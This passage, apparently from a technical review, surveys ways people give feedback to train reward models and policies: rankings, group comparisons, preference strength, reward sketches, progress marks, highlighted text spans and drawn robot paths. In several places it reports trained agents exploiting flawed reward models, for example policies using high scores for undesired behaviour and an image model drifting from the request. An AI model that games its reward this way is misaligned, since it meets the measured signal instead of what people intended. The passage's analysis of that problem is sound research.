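A developer can also put more than two options into each question. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) describes a ranking of several items as a "higher-capacity communication channel" with the person. But some of the pairwise comparisons in a ranking follow from the others, so they add no information. Ranking four clips gives six pairs but at most 4.6 bits of information, and ranking nine gives 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits.

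A program that treats the pairs as separate answers therefore counts some of the evidence more than once. OpenAI met this problem with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) reports that the developers put all the pairs from one prompt into a single training step, because the pairs were so closely related that the reward model otherwise overfitted.

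The Plackett-Luce model handles the ranking as a whole. It assumes that the person picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. If $R_1, \dots, R_K$ are the reward model's totals for the clips, in the order the person gave, then

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{R_j}}$$

With two clips, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For three clips with totals of 2, 1 and 0, the chance that the person ranks them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. Training adjusts the totals to make people's actual rankings more probable.

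Ranking saves less human judgement than the number of pairs suggests. Four clips form six pairs, but a person can sort them with at most five well-chosen comparisons. Ranking does save viewing time, since five separate pairs would mean watching ten clips instead of four. However, similar clips are hard to rank.

An AI annotator does not get tired, so Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, rank three, four or five camera images of a simulated robot arm by how far the task had progressed. On each of three tasks, at least one of those ranking sizes roughly matched or beat pairwise comparisons, and the best setting reached an average success rate of 86 per cent. The best size varied, so a developer would have to find it by trial. Splitting the same rankings into pairs worked about as well as using the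 Plackett-Luce formula.

### Comparing whole groups

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the person choose which behaviours to compare. Their interface arranges clips of an agent in a circular chart, with similar behaviours next to each other. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, on which three reward models disagree, and coloured lines mark comparisons the person has already made. The person selects two groups, moves any misplaced clips, and says which group comes closer to the desired behaviour.

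The program draws pairs from groups of $m$ and $n$ clips, taking as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group so that every clip appears at least once. When the researchers used all $m \times n$ pairs instead, the policy often got stuck on mediocre behaviour. They taught a simulated one-legged robot a double backflip with this interface in 34 minutes, using 1,032 pairs.

The paper's main result is a policy return 69 per cent higher than with pairwise comparison, but the feedback came from programs rather than people. The programs gave feedback on six simulated tasks, including running, reaching for a target and driving a car up a hill, with five training runs per task and method. The program that simulated a person exploring the chart selected groups by their true reward, which a real user could only estimate by eye. It also supplied more data, about 690 pairs on average against 400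 for pairwise comparison. When both methods had the same number of pairs, the remaining advantage was not statistically significant, and groups that the algorithm chose without any exploration did worse than ordinary pairs.

Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work also tried both interfaces. They trained the one-legged robot to move right, giving 21 minutes of feedback through each interface.

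| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the wrong winner | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |

The group interface produced 86.7 per cent more pairs in the same time. The difference in reward was 61 per cent, but with ten participants it was not statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more efficient and more useful, but also harder to use. The participant with the best result called it more mentally demanding. People without a background in the field might find it harder still, and Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that the chart would work for a language model's huge range of outputs.

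### Asking how strong a preference is

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that a choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. Suppose the coffee robot's owner prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and a slow one to a spill. This ranking doesn't settle whether the robot should take a shortcut that saves ten seconds but carries a 5 per cent risk of a spill, because that depends on how much worse a spill is than a delay. The Bradley-Terry model can estimate strength indirectly, from how often people choose each option, but this takes many answers about similar pairs.

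*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the distinguishability query, which asks more directly how strong a preference is. The person sees two pairs of clips, says which pair is easier to judge, and then judges only that one. If one pair has a spill in one clip and the other pair differs by a second in speed, the owner would pick the first pair and choose the clip without the spill. The learner infers that the difference in reward is larger in that pair. Each query has four possible answers, so it can provide up to two bits of information, and the person never has to judge the harder pair. On robot movement and object-handling tasks, the method learned faster than earlier ones.

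The conclusion about strength fails when a pair is easy to judge for some other reason. If the camera angle hides a near miss with the laptop, the owner may find a small difference in speed easier to judge, and the learner would give speed too much weight.

For language models, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses labels for which of two existing preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, training has to make the reward gap between A and B larger than the gap between C and D. Suppose the model puts these gaps at 1 and 0.4. An ordinary comparison of A and B would add a penalty of 0.31. The new rule first subtracts the C-D gap from the A-B gap, which leaves 0.6 and raises the penalty to 0.44, so training widens the A-B gap further. One version of this method predicted unseen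 preferences more accurately than training with the exact differences in score. The researchers computed the strength labels from AI-generated scores and left out close calls, so the labels were probably cleaner than human ones would be.

### Showing the annotator more

Some comparisons go wrong because the annotator can't see what happened. Methods that use a vision-language model as the judge often show it only the last image of each trajectory. Two robot arms may finish in nearly the same position even though one took a direct route and the other wandered.

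*VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) adds the robot's missing motion to the picture as a line. The software records the gripper's positions throughout the attempt, converts them to points in the image using the camera's known position and angle, and joins the points with a line that darkens from bright yellow as time passes. The judge, a version of ChatGPT, describes how well each picture meets the goal, then picks the better one or states no preference.

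On pairs with nearly identical end states, the judge agreed with the task's built-in reward 68 per cent of the time without the line and 84 per cent of the time with it. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, adding the line raises the information in each answer from 0.10 to 0.37 bits, almost a fourfold gain from changing only the question. These percentages exclude pairs on which the judge had no preference, because the software discarded them.

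The policies improved as well, from success rates below 50 per cent to around 80 per cent on three simulated tasks. But the full method also changed how the reward model trains, by penalising rewards under which the current policy scores badly, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the drawn line. The line helps less when something blocks the camera's view or the angle is unusual.

### The missing reason

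None of these answers includes the person's reason. The judge in VARP may pick an arm's path because it is short or because it stays away from an obstacle, and the reward model receives the same label either way.

Well-chosen pairs can sometimes reveal the reason for a preference. If the owner cares about exactly one of the coffee robot's four measurements, one pair can narrow the list to two and a second can identify the right one, so two correct answers give the robot the same information as the comment about the laptop. With 64 possible concerns, six correct answers are enough, provided that the robot can find clips that halve the remaining list each time.

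Choosing better comparisons only helps with concerns the system already represents. Suppose the owner objects to the arm passing over a sleeping cat, but none of the robot's measurements involves the cat. Networks that all ignore the cat will not disagree about it, so a program that looks for disagreement won't seek out comparisons that involve it. The DeepMind system has a similar weakness because its hundred networks all work from the same internal summary of each response. If that summary omits something, none of them can take it into account. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model as future work.

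They also suggest that an AI system could propose a reason why one response is better and ask the person to confirm it. The person would still answer yes or no, so the cat's owner could not bring up the cat until the system proposed it as a reason.

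## What can people convey by marking a recording of the agent's behaviour?

If the cat's owner can mark the recording, they don't have to wait for the system to propose the cat as a reason. They can pause the recording when the arm passes over the cat, or circle the cat, even if no programmer put it on a list. The marks in this section all judge or explain behaviour that has already happened. The next section covers instructions, such as a path that someone draws to show the robot where to go next.

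### Drawing a curve under the recording

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had people watch recordings of a robot arm and use the mouse to draw a curve under each one, showing how close the robot was to finishing the task. They called this reward sketching. The curve ranges from 0 to 1, with higher values closer to completion and a green band at the top for frames in which the robot has done the task. The screen shows the video frame at the cursor's position, so the annotator can move back and forth through the recording while drawing. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute.

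A reward sketch for clip B of the coffee robot might have these heights:

| Time | What happens | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | the arm lifts the cup | 0.10 |
| 4 s | the cup is halfway across the desk | 0.50 |
| 6 s | the cup passes close to the laptop | 0.20 |
| 9 s | the cup is clear of the laptop | 0.60 |
| 12 s | the cup stands at the far side | 0.95 |

The dip at six seconds shows when the trouble happened, which a choice of clip A over clip B can't do.

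Annotators largely agreed on which moments in an episode were better than others, but they drew on different scales. A second person might let the curve fall from 0.8 to 0.5 beside the laptop. A network trained to reproduce the heights would then have to give the same picture both 0.2 and 0.5. Cabi and colleagues trained the network on the order of the frames instead. Take two frames from one episode, $x_q$ and $x_t$, where the curve is more than 0.2 higher at $x_q$. If $r$ is the network's score, the penalty is

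$$\max\{0,\; r(x_t) - r(x_q) + 0.1\}$$

which is zero once the better frame scores at least 0.1 higher. Suppose a half-trained network gives 0.40 to the frame at four seconds and 0.45 to the frame at six. The penalty is 0.15, and training pushes the first score up and the second one down. Both annotators' curves lead to this correction. A cautious annotator whose curve dips by less than 0.2 would contribute nothing about the laptop.

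A second penalty, with ten times the weight, uses the only part of the scale on which all annotators had the same instruction. It applies when a frame that the annotator drew above 0.85, roughly the green band, scores below 0.9, or when any other frame scores above 0.7.

Apart from that threshold, the network learns from a sketch as if it were a set of comparisons between moments in one recording. Differences of 0.2 allow about five distinct heights. If an annotator sets the height independently at ten moments, the sketch carries at most $10 \log_2 5$, or 23 bits. The real figure is lower because the heights at successive moments are strongly correlated.

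The trained network then scored every recording in an archive, including many made for other tasks, and reinforcement learning used those scores to train a policy without moving the robot. For lifting a green block, people had sketched 894 episodes, and the archive held about 37,900. The policy lifted familiar blocks in 80 per cent of trials and stacked them on a red object in 60 per cent. With unfamiliar green objects, the rates were 50 per cent for lifting and 40 per cent for stacking. Each of these figures comes from only ten starting positions. In a larger test, another policy lifted a cloth in 74 per cent of 50 trials.

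Policies trained only on recordings of the task itself failed almost every time, so the large archive was essential. The results show that sketches are good enough to train a real robot. Pairwise comparisons might have done as well, since a reward model trained on them could have labelled the same archive, but the researchers did not test this.

Sketches did not prevent over-optimisation either. Early reward networks gave high scores to some undesired behaviour, and the policies exploited this. Annotators sketched some of those episodes and the researchers retrained the network. After two or three rounds of this, the scores were usually satisfactory. In another experiment, a person kept sketching while the robot learned to plug in a USB stick. With sketches of 100 demonstrations and about 65 further sketches, the robot's success rate passed 80 per cent within eight hours.

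The method suits tasks where people can easily tell which of two moments is further along. Cabi and colleagues expect trouble with repeating movements such as walking, and with tasks where variable speed matters. The coffee robot's owner could easily draw the near miss with the laptop, but would struggle to draw "slow down when the cup is full".

### Teaching an agent to avoid hazards

An agent that learns by trial and error has to fall off a cliff to find out that falling is bad. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used reward sketches to avoid this. The agent had to eat three apples in a simulated arena. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

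Contractors first spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. A network learned from their recordings to predict the camera image that would follow each action, which gave the researchers a simulator in which falling did no harm. The simulator produced 500 short clips from random actions, and a contractor drew a curve for each. A second round added 200 clips that the first reward model had scored especially high or low, since those were likely to expose its mistakes. The finished agent repeatedly simulated 128 possible sequences of actions and followed the one with the highest predicted reward.

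Contractors sketched a curve with heights from −1 to 1, which rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near the edge. Here the reward model learned the heights themselves, so it preserved the distinction between acceptable and unsafe behaviour. Only one contractor drew the sketches in each round, which probably made differences in scale between contractors less of a problem.

The agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent with access to the true score ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times while learning. Training with sketches involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them accidental falls by the contractors while exploring.

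When the contractors gave only the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", the agent ate barely one apple. "Good" applied only to eating an apple, and only about ten of the first 500 clips showed that. The curves also provided useful feedback on every clip in which the agent came closer to an apple and then missed it. Adding a label for "getting closer" might remove some of this advantage.

The 700 sketches took ten hours, or about 51 seconds each, although the paper also gives a figure of 90 seconds per sketch. In the 2017 experiment a comparison took three to five seconds, so a sketch took as long as 10 to 30 comparisons. To be worth the time, a sketch would have to teach the reward model at least as much as those comparisons would, and Rahtz and colleagues did not test whether it does. The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches.

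Another problem was that the curves followed the distance to the nearest apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to an apple and stand there. The researchers had to program a bonus for the moment when a nearby apple disappeared.

The method also works best when people can see danger coming. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, so the curve has no gradual descent for the robot to learn from.

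### Marking progress and setbacks

People can mark a recording more quickly by clicking on the moments when things got better or worse. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues collected 5.1 million such marks on about 365,000 episodes. In each five-minute episode, one player in a simulated house gave instructions or asked questions, and another, usually an agent, tried to comply. If an agent was asked to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, it might get a positive mark for picking up the roll and a negative one for dropping it.

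The researchers avoided pairwise comparisons because two free-form episodes may differ in their rooms, conversations and tasks, which makes it hard to say which went better. Two moments in the same episode are much easier to compare.

If a person places a positive mark between two moments, the program counts this as a preference for the later one. A negative mark reverses the preference. If both kinds of mark fall between the two moments, the program skips that pair. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each preference, replacing a clip's total with $U$, the reward model's score for everything the agent has seen and heard up to a given moment. In preliminary tests, this procedure worked better than training a network to predict the marks directly.

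The agent's reward at each step is the change in $U$, so it has no incentive to stand next to an apple. Suppose $U$ rises from 1 to 3 as the coffee robot approaches its destination. If the robot backs away and approaches again, it loses 2 and regains 2, so it earns no more than it would from a single approach.

The agent first learned to imitate people. After reinforcement learning on the marks, it succeeded in 89 per cent of live interactions, which was 93 per cent of the rate people achieved in the same role and clearly higher than the imitation-only agent's rate. On a task to put one object next to another, its success rate roughly doubled. In a separate test with towers of objects, two rounds of new recordings, marks and training produced an agent that did better than people. However, the study compared the marks with further imitation, and it used 5.1 million marks, which is a lot of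 feedback.

Each mark concerns a local change, so marking can discourage necessary detours. If the coffee robot has to put down the cup and move a chair before it can reach the desk, annotators may mark putting down the cup as a setback. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent trained on such marks may avoid such a step even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

### Boxes around what matters

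A mark in time doesn't show which part of the picture mattered, so a reward model trained on curves could also credit a patch of sunlight on the desk. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) present EXPAND, a method in which a person labels an action as good or bad and uses boxes to show which objects mattered for that judgement. Software finds and tracks the objects, so the person mostly has to deselect irrelevant ones.

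The program then makes several copies of the picture and blurs everything outside the boxes to a different degree in each. If $M$ is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, and $G(x)$ is a blurred version of the picture $x$, each copy is

$$x' = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot G(x)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The agent's network estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, and training uses the copies in two ways. The person's label applies to every copy, so an action that was bad in the original picture is also bad in the blurred ones. A second penalty grows when the network's estimates for the original and a copy differ.

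Suppose the coffee robot's owner labels a move in clip B as bad and draws boxes around the cup and the laptop. The program blurs the unmarked patch of sunlight by different amounts in different copies of the clip but keeps the label the same, so the network learns to ignore the sunlight. If the owner forgets to mark the cat, the program would blur it too, and training would teach the robot that the cat doesn't matter.

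A simulated annotator supplied both the labels and the boxes in tests on a simple taxi simulation and four Atari games. EXPAND reached near-optimal play in Pong and the taxi task with 35 per cent fewer labels than the methods it was compared with. In Enduro, a driving game, it needed 80,000 steps of play to reach a score that took an earlier method 120,000. The annotator gave feedback at fixed intervals, so fewer steps also meant fewer labels. The paper's claim of a reduction of more than 30 per cent in human signals is based on these results. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, adding boxes to the good and bad labels gave no improvement.

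In one control experiment, blurring or cropping pictures without regard to the boxes didn't help, so the gain came from using the boxes to choose what to leave sharp. In another, the researchers trained the network directly to focus its attention on the boxes, and it failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. How much the marks help therefore depends on how the software uses them.

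Boxes reduce people's effort by less than they reduce the number of labels needed, because drawing them takes time. Guan and colleagues also ran Enduro with human trainers, three times per method. In half an hour, people gave an average of 2,405 plain labels or 2,026 labels with boxes, so a label with boxes took about 19 per cent longer. If people needed 30 per cent fewer labels when they added boxes, they would save roughly 17 per cent of their time, though this estimate combines a simulated saving with human timings. The agents trained with boxes played significantly better after the same half hour. In all these experiments the agent also received the game's own score, so the labels and boxes only had to supplement a goal, not define one.

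### Predicting the marks from a few examples

A person needs to mark only a few pictures if a network can learn to predict where they would mark the rest. In *ViSaRL*, Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024) had an annotator click on the relevant parts of ten random frames for each real-robot task. The program turned the clicks on each frame into a map with a soft bright spot at each click, and a network trained on these maps learned to produce one for any frame. In a simulated test, maps learned from five marked frames looked much like maps learned from thirty, although the measured error fell with more frames.

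A second network received the pictures and maps together, with three quarters of the patches hidden, and learned to fill in the gaps. The policy then used this network's internal summary of the scene. On a real robot arm that learned from ten demonstrations per task, adding the maps raised successes from 14 to 27 in 40 attempts. The gain was largest for putting an apple in a bowl, where successes rose from one to six in ten attempts.

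A ready-made network that predicts what draws people's attention in ordinary photographs reliably found the robot's arm but missed the drawer handle and the goal. The clicks therefore added knowledge of the task that general training on pictures had not provided. The benefit again depended on how the system used this knowledge. In simulation, giving the policy the map alongside the picture raised the average success rate from 46 to 58 per cent, but using the map to black out the parts of the picture it did not highlight lowered the rate to 36 per cent.

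These clicks don't show whether the behaviour was good or bad, so the demonstrations, or a built-in reward in simulation, still had to define the task. Liang, Thomason and Bıyık expect the clicking to become tedious for more complex tasks and for video.

### Faults in text, images and screens

A long written answer, like a long recording, can be good in one place and bad in another. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) first showed the value of scoring the parts of a text separately, without collecting any new human feedback. They used an automatic toxicity scorer to train a small language model, GPT-2, to avoid toxic text. Training with one score for each finished text reduced the average toxicity of the model's worst outputs from 0.192 to 0.130. Using the same scorer to measure how much each sentence changed the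 toxicity reduced the average to 0.081.

People marked faulty passages in answers to factual questions and labelled each one as irrelevant or repetitive, factually wrong, or incomplete. They rarely agreed on exactly where a fault began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. As with reward sketches, the researchers trained on the part of the feedback that people agreed on, so they gave rewards by the sentence or part of a sentence and scored completeness for the whole answer.

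Marking the faults in one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing four answers to the same question. The model trained on marks made fewer errors of all three kinds than one trained on comparisons. But in a direct vote on overall quality across 200 questions, people preferred its answer 61 times (30.5 per cent) and the other model's 49 times (24.5 per cent), a margin that chance could easily produce. Marks in separate categories don't show how much each category matters, so the researchers had to choose the weights themselves. Without the penalty for irrelevance, the answers grew from about 102 words to 179 as the model copied out its sources.

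*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) converts the marks into pairwise comparisons. People highlight what they like and dislike in an answer and tick reasons. The language model then rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each new version is paired with the one before it as the preferred answer, so the two differ mainly in the passage the person disliked.

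Annotating two answers in this way took 455 seconds on average, and choosing the better one took 419. The times were close because people spent most of them reading. In a blind test, the resulting model had a rating of 1,634 on the scale used for chess, and a model trained on the plain choices had 1,465. With a gap of 169 points, the higher-rated model would win about 73 per cent of direct contests, but the test used 263 human judgements, so the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. The researchers didn't test a model that revised its answers without human marks, so some of the gain may come from the revising itself.

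In image generation, Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, had people place points on the faults in 18,000 pictures, such as hands with too many fingers. They averaged the marks of three annotators per picture and trained a network to predict them. Another image model could then repaint only the predicted faults. Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, use such predictions during training. Let $I_0$ be the original model's picture, $I$ the new model's picture from the same starting point, and $M$ the predicted faulty region. Training maximises

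$$r(I) - \beta\,\lVert (1 - M) \odot (I_0 - I) \rVert$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the penalty for changes outside the region. This limits over-optimisation by narrowing what the model may change. In one of their examples, training on the score alone turned a request for a stop sign into an entirely different picture. With the regional penalty the composition stayed the same and the fault disappeared. The method depends on good predictions of the faulty region, and for some faults those came from an ordinary classifier with no human marks at all.

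Designers already mark up screens as part of their work. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 designers at a large technology company to judge AI-generated web pages in four ways: ranking two pages, writing comments, drawing on a screenshot or editing the page. They converted about 1,500 responses into pairs and trained several models on them. Drawings and edits produced clearly better models than rankings, and the pairs made from them led to less disagreement. The best model beat GPT-5, then a leading proprietary model, in the researchers' own comparison.

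Those models design screens, but two systems from 2026 apply some of the same forms of feedback to agents that operate a computer. Both use AI models in place of people. In *ComputerSD* (2026), a strong model scores each step of a recording and writes guidance for it, much as a person might draw a curve and add notes. A smaller model learns to imitate this feedback and then supplies it while the agent trains. In *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a program draws a red cross or a blue arrow on the screenshot where the agent proposes to act, and a critic model predicts the consequences. The mark helps the critic see the action, like the line that VARP drew along the gripper's path, but it contains no human judgement.

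### Where, but not why

Suppose the coffee robot's owner circles the laptop in clip B. If the only possible concerns are the four measurements from the earlier example, the circle picks out the one that involves the laptop, so it provides the same two bits as the comment "B goes too close to the laptop". Now suppose the robot has already learned that the laptop matters, and four possible rules remain: keep the cup at a distance, never pass above the laptop, slow down near it, or avoid all electronic devices. The circle fits all four equally well, so it provides no information about which one is right.

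More marks can narrow down the possible reasons for a low rating. If the owner's curve dips whenever the cup passes beside the laptop, even at low speed, the owner is less likely to mean "slow down". But the robot then has to work out the reason from many examples, as it would with comparisons.

Some faults also have no location in the picture. If an object that the prompt asked for is missing, annotators have nowhere obvious to put the point. Liang, He and colleagues suspect that this made the annotators' marks for mismatches with the prompt less reliable. Their network's predictions correlated only 0.21 with the human marks for mismatches, compared with 0.56 for implausible details. They also asked annotators to click on the words in the prompt that the picture got wrong, which lets them mark a missing object.

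The software must also decide what to conclude about everything the person left unmarked, and the systems differ:

| System | How training treats an unmarked part |
|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | as irrelevant to the decision |
| Wu, Hu and colleagues | as free of the fault in question |
| Xing, Saha and colleagues | as something to leave unchanged |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | as neither approved nor rejected |

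The last reading is the most cautious. CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement on which exact passages people marked and why, but they had not asked anyone to mark everything. One person may have overlooked a fault that another noticed, and would agree it was a fault if asked.

A mark alone doesn't give the reason for it, so several of these systems attach a label, such as "good", "factually wrong" or a ticked box. CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether people need to supply the reason, or whether a language model could guess what was wrong from the highlighted passage alone.

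## Can a drawing tell an agent what to do?

People can also draw before the agent acts. The coffee robot's owner could take a picture from the robot's camera and draw a line on it from the cup, around the laptop, to the far side of the desk. This line is a trajectory sketch, a path drawn on a camera image to show how a robot should move.

A drawn path can carry far more information than a choice between two clips. Suppose the owner places four points on a 16-by-16 grid and can reliably hit any of its 256 squares. Each point then carries up to 8 bits and the whole path up to 32, as much as 32 perfect comparisons. But nearly all of that information concerns a single trip, and the same path may run across the laptop if somebody moves it tomorrow.

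Researchers have used drawings as an input that a policy learns to follow, as demonstrations that a policy imitates, and as a way to redirect a policy that already works. None of the systems below fits a reward model to human choices. Their experiments compare drawings with written instructions, photographs and physical demonstrations, so they don't show whether drawings work better than pairwise comparisons that take the same effort.

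### Learning to follow a drawn path

A policy can follow drawn lines only if its training data pairs lines with movements, but drawing a line by hand for every recording in a large archive would be tedious. *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023) presents RT-Trajectory, a system that uses a program to draw them. It reuses about 73,000 recordings of people steering a robot by remote control through 542 kitchen tasks. For each recording, the program draws the path the gripper took, much as VARP did for its judge, but on a blank picture. The line's colours show the passage of time and, in one version, the gripper's height. A green circle marks where the gripper closes on an object, and a blue circle marks where it lets go.

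The policy receives this picture together with the camera images and learns to reproduce the recorded movements. Whatever the original task was, each recording becomes an example of a robot following its line perfectly. After training, a person draws a new line on the robot's first camera image, and the policy tries to follow it.

The researchers tested seven skills that were missing from the training data, such as folding a towel, picking an object off a chair and turning a swivel chair. Each policy had 64 attempts:

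| What the policy received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| written instruction (RT-1, same robot data) | 17% |
| written instruction (RT-2, robot data plus images and questions from the web) | 11% |
| photograph of the finished scene | 26% |
| drawn path | 50% |
| drawn path with heights | 67% |

The instruction "fold the towel" is unlike any in the training data, but the arm moves much as it does when picking something up and putting it down elsewhere, so a line drawn for folding looks much like lines the policy has already followed. The researchers checked how new the movements were by finding the closest training path to each test path. Putting fruit in a tall bowl was close to some familiar movements, but many of the other paths were clearly further from the training data than the familiar skills were.

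The comparison with words is somewhat uneven because the researchers planned the robot's movement when they drew the lines, while a policy that receives only a sentence has to do its own planning. The table therefore shows that the robot can carry out a person's plan for an unfamiliar task. This is still useful because a person who sees the robot fail can draw a different line instead of collecting more data. The policy changed its behaviour reproducibly when the line changed, and it managed new tasks in four unfamiliar rooms with a small or moderate amount of redrawing.

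### Drawing the finished scene

For some chores, the result matters much more than the route. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on drawings of how the scene should look at the end. For the coffee robot, the drawing would show a desk with the cup on its far side, but not whether to go round the laptop or over it.

Training again required drawings for an existing archive, this time of about 80,000 recordings. One person drew outlines for 500 final frames. The researchers used these to adapt a network that had learned to turn photographs into line drawings, and the network then drew the final frame of every recording. When training the policy, the researchers sometimes added colour to the drawings, or replaced them with edge-detected pictures or the original photographs, so that the policy would cope with different amounts of detail.

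The policy did about as well as the language-conditioned RT-1 on five of six ordinary skills, including opening drawers and moving one object next to another. The exception was turning a can or bottle upright. The policy usually put the object in the right place but didn't turn it, whereas RT-1 turned it but placed it less accurately. For someone who cares mainly that the can is upright, the instruction "place the can upright" would work better than a drawing.

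Drawings worked better than words when the instruction was ambiguous, as with "move the apple near the orange" on a counter with two oranges. In 15 such cases, the average error in the objects' final positions was 4.5 pixels with a drawing and 8.0 with words. Human raters scored the policy that followed drawings 2.4 times as high for doing the right task and 2.8 times as high for the right arrangement. Some of the instructions, such as "complete the rainbow", were unlike anything in RT-1's training, so part of the gap is due to RT-1's narrow vocabulary. The gap would shrink with a policy that understands more language.

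Drawings also worked better than photographs in crowded scenes. When Sundaresan and colleagues added five to nine irrelevant objects to the counter, the policy that worked from a photograph of the goal often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. It got stuck retrying in 67 per cent of attempts, compared with 13 per cent for the policy that worked from a drawing. A person who draws the scene leaves out the clutter, which shows the policy what to ignore. The researchers did not test the language-conditioned policy in these scenes, so the result doesn't show that drawings work better than words when there is clutter.

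The main tests used outlines traced over a picture, so their results understate how much the quality of the drawing mattered. When people instead drew freehand beside a reference picture, the error for moving one object near another rose from 3.5 to 7.2 pixels, which is worse than the 5.4 pixels RT-1 achieved from words on the same skill. There were only five freehand attempts per skill, and the loss was small for opening drawers. But a user who wants a new arrangement has no photograph of it, so they can trace only the objects that stay put and have to judge by eye where the others should go.

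### Turning flat drawings into demonstrations

A drawing can also replace a physical demonstration. Demonstrating a task to a robot arm means guiding it by hand or with a joystick, then rearranging the objects and starting again. In *L2D2* (Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2025), the person instead draws the arm's path over a photograph of the scene on a tablet. Sliders set the gripper's rotation at chosen points on the path, and buttons open or close the gripper. The person names the important objects, and software finds them in the photograph, moves them to random places in it and fills in the background where they were. The coffee robot's owner could then draw a path for each of twenty laptop positions without moving the laptop, and the policy would learn how the path depends on where the laptop is.

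A line on a flat image leaves out how far the gripper should be from the camera. Mehta and colleagues measure the loss as the share of the variation in the gripper's position that lies along the camera's line of sight:

$$I_{\text{loss}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

Here $z$ is the distance from the camera, and $x$ and $y$ are the directions visible in the image. Suppose the coffee robot's gripper moves evenly through a space 100 centimetres wide, 60 deep and 20 high. Variance grows with the square of length, so the three directions contribute in the ratio 10,000 to 3,600 to 400. A camera looking straight down loses 400/14,000 of the variance, about 3 per cent. A camera at the front edge of the desk, looking across its depth, loses 26 per cent. The researchers place the camera where the loss is smallest.

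Three per cent can still ruin a task, because the formula treats a centimetre of height the same as a centimetre of width. Gu and colleagues note that a robot only a few centimetres off will fail to pick up an object. In L2D2, a neural network converts each point on the image into a position in space. Under the overhead camera, each image point could correspond to many heights, and a network that minimises its squared error will output their average, about 10 centimetres above the desk. That height would work for carrying a cup, but it is too high for grasping a low block.

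A few physical demonstrations supply the missing height. The program first adjusts the network to the positions in those demonstrations and uses it to convert all the drawings again. It then trains the policy on the improved drawings and finally on the physical demonstrations. The physical demonstrations come last because the drawings are more numerous and, in a single mixed dataset, would outweigh what the demonstrations show about contact.

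In tests with expert users, policies trained on 50 drawings and 10 physical demonstrations lifted a block and pushed a bowl about as successfully as policies trained on 60 physical demonstrations. Policies trained on the drawings alone did significantly worse on both tasks. Those trained on the 10 demonstrations alone did significantly worse at lifting, where the object's position varied more.

Twelve people who had never used a drawing interface for robots then taught an arm to scoop food from a bowl and to put a block in a bin. They could make about 20 drawings in the time it took to give 10 physical demonstrations. Much of the saved time probably came from the software that moved the objects, since joystick users had to rearrange the table between demonstrations. The policies trained from drawings did not differ significantly from those trained with a joystick, but each policy had only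 ten test runs, too few to rule out a real difference in success. Eight of the twelve preferred drawing.

*Sketch-to-Skill* (Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses a second drawing to recover the missing dimension. A person draws the same path on pictures from two cameras, ideally placed at right angles to each other. A network trained on recordings of a robot moving around turns the two drawings into a smooth three-dimensional path. The robot follows this path without adjusting to what the cameras show, and the program records the camera images and movements as a demonstration. Slightly altered versions of the path provide more demonstrations from the same two drawings.

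The policy imitates these recordings and then improves through reinforcement learning. In addition to the reward for finishing the task, the program gives a bonus for moving as in the drawings:

$$\hat{r} = r + \lambda \log D$$

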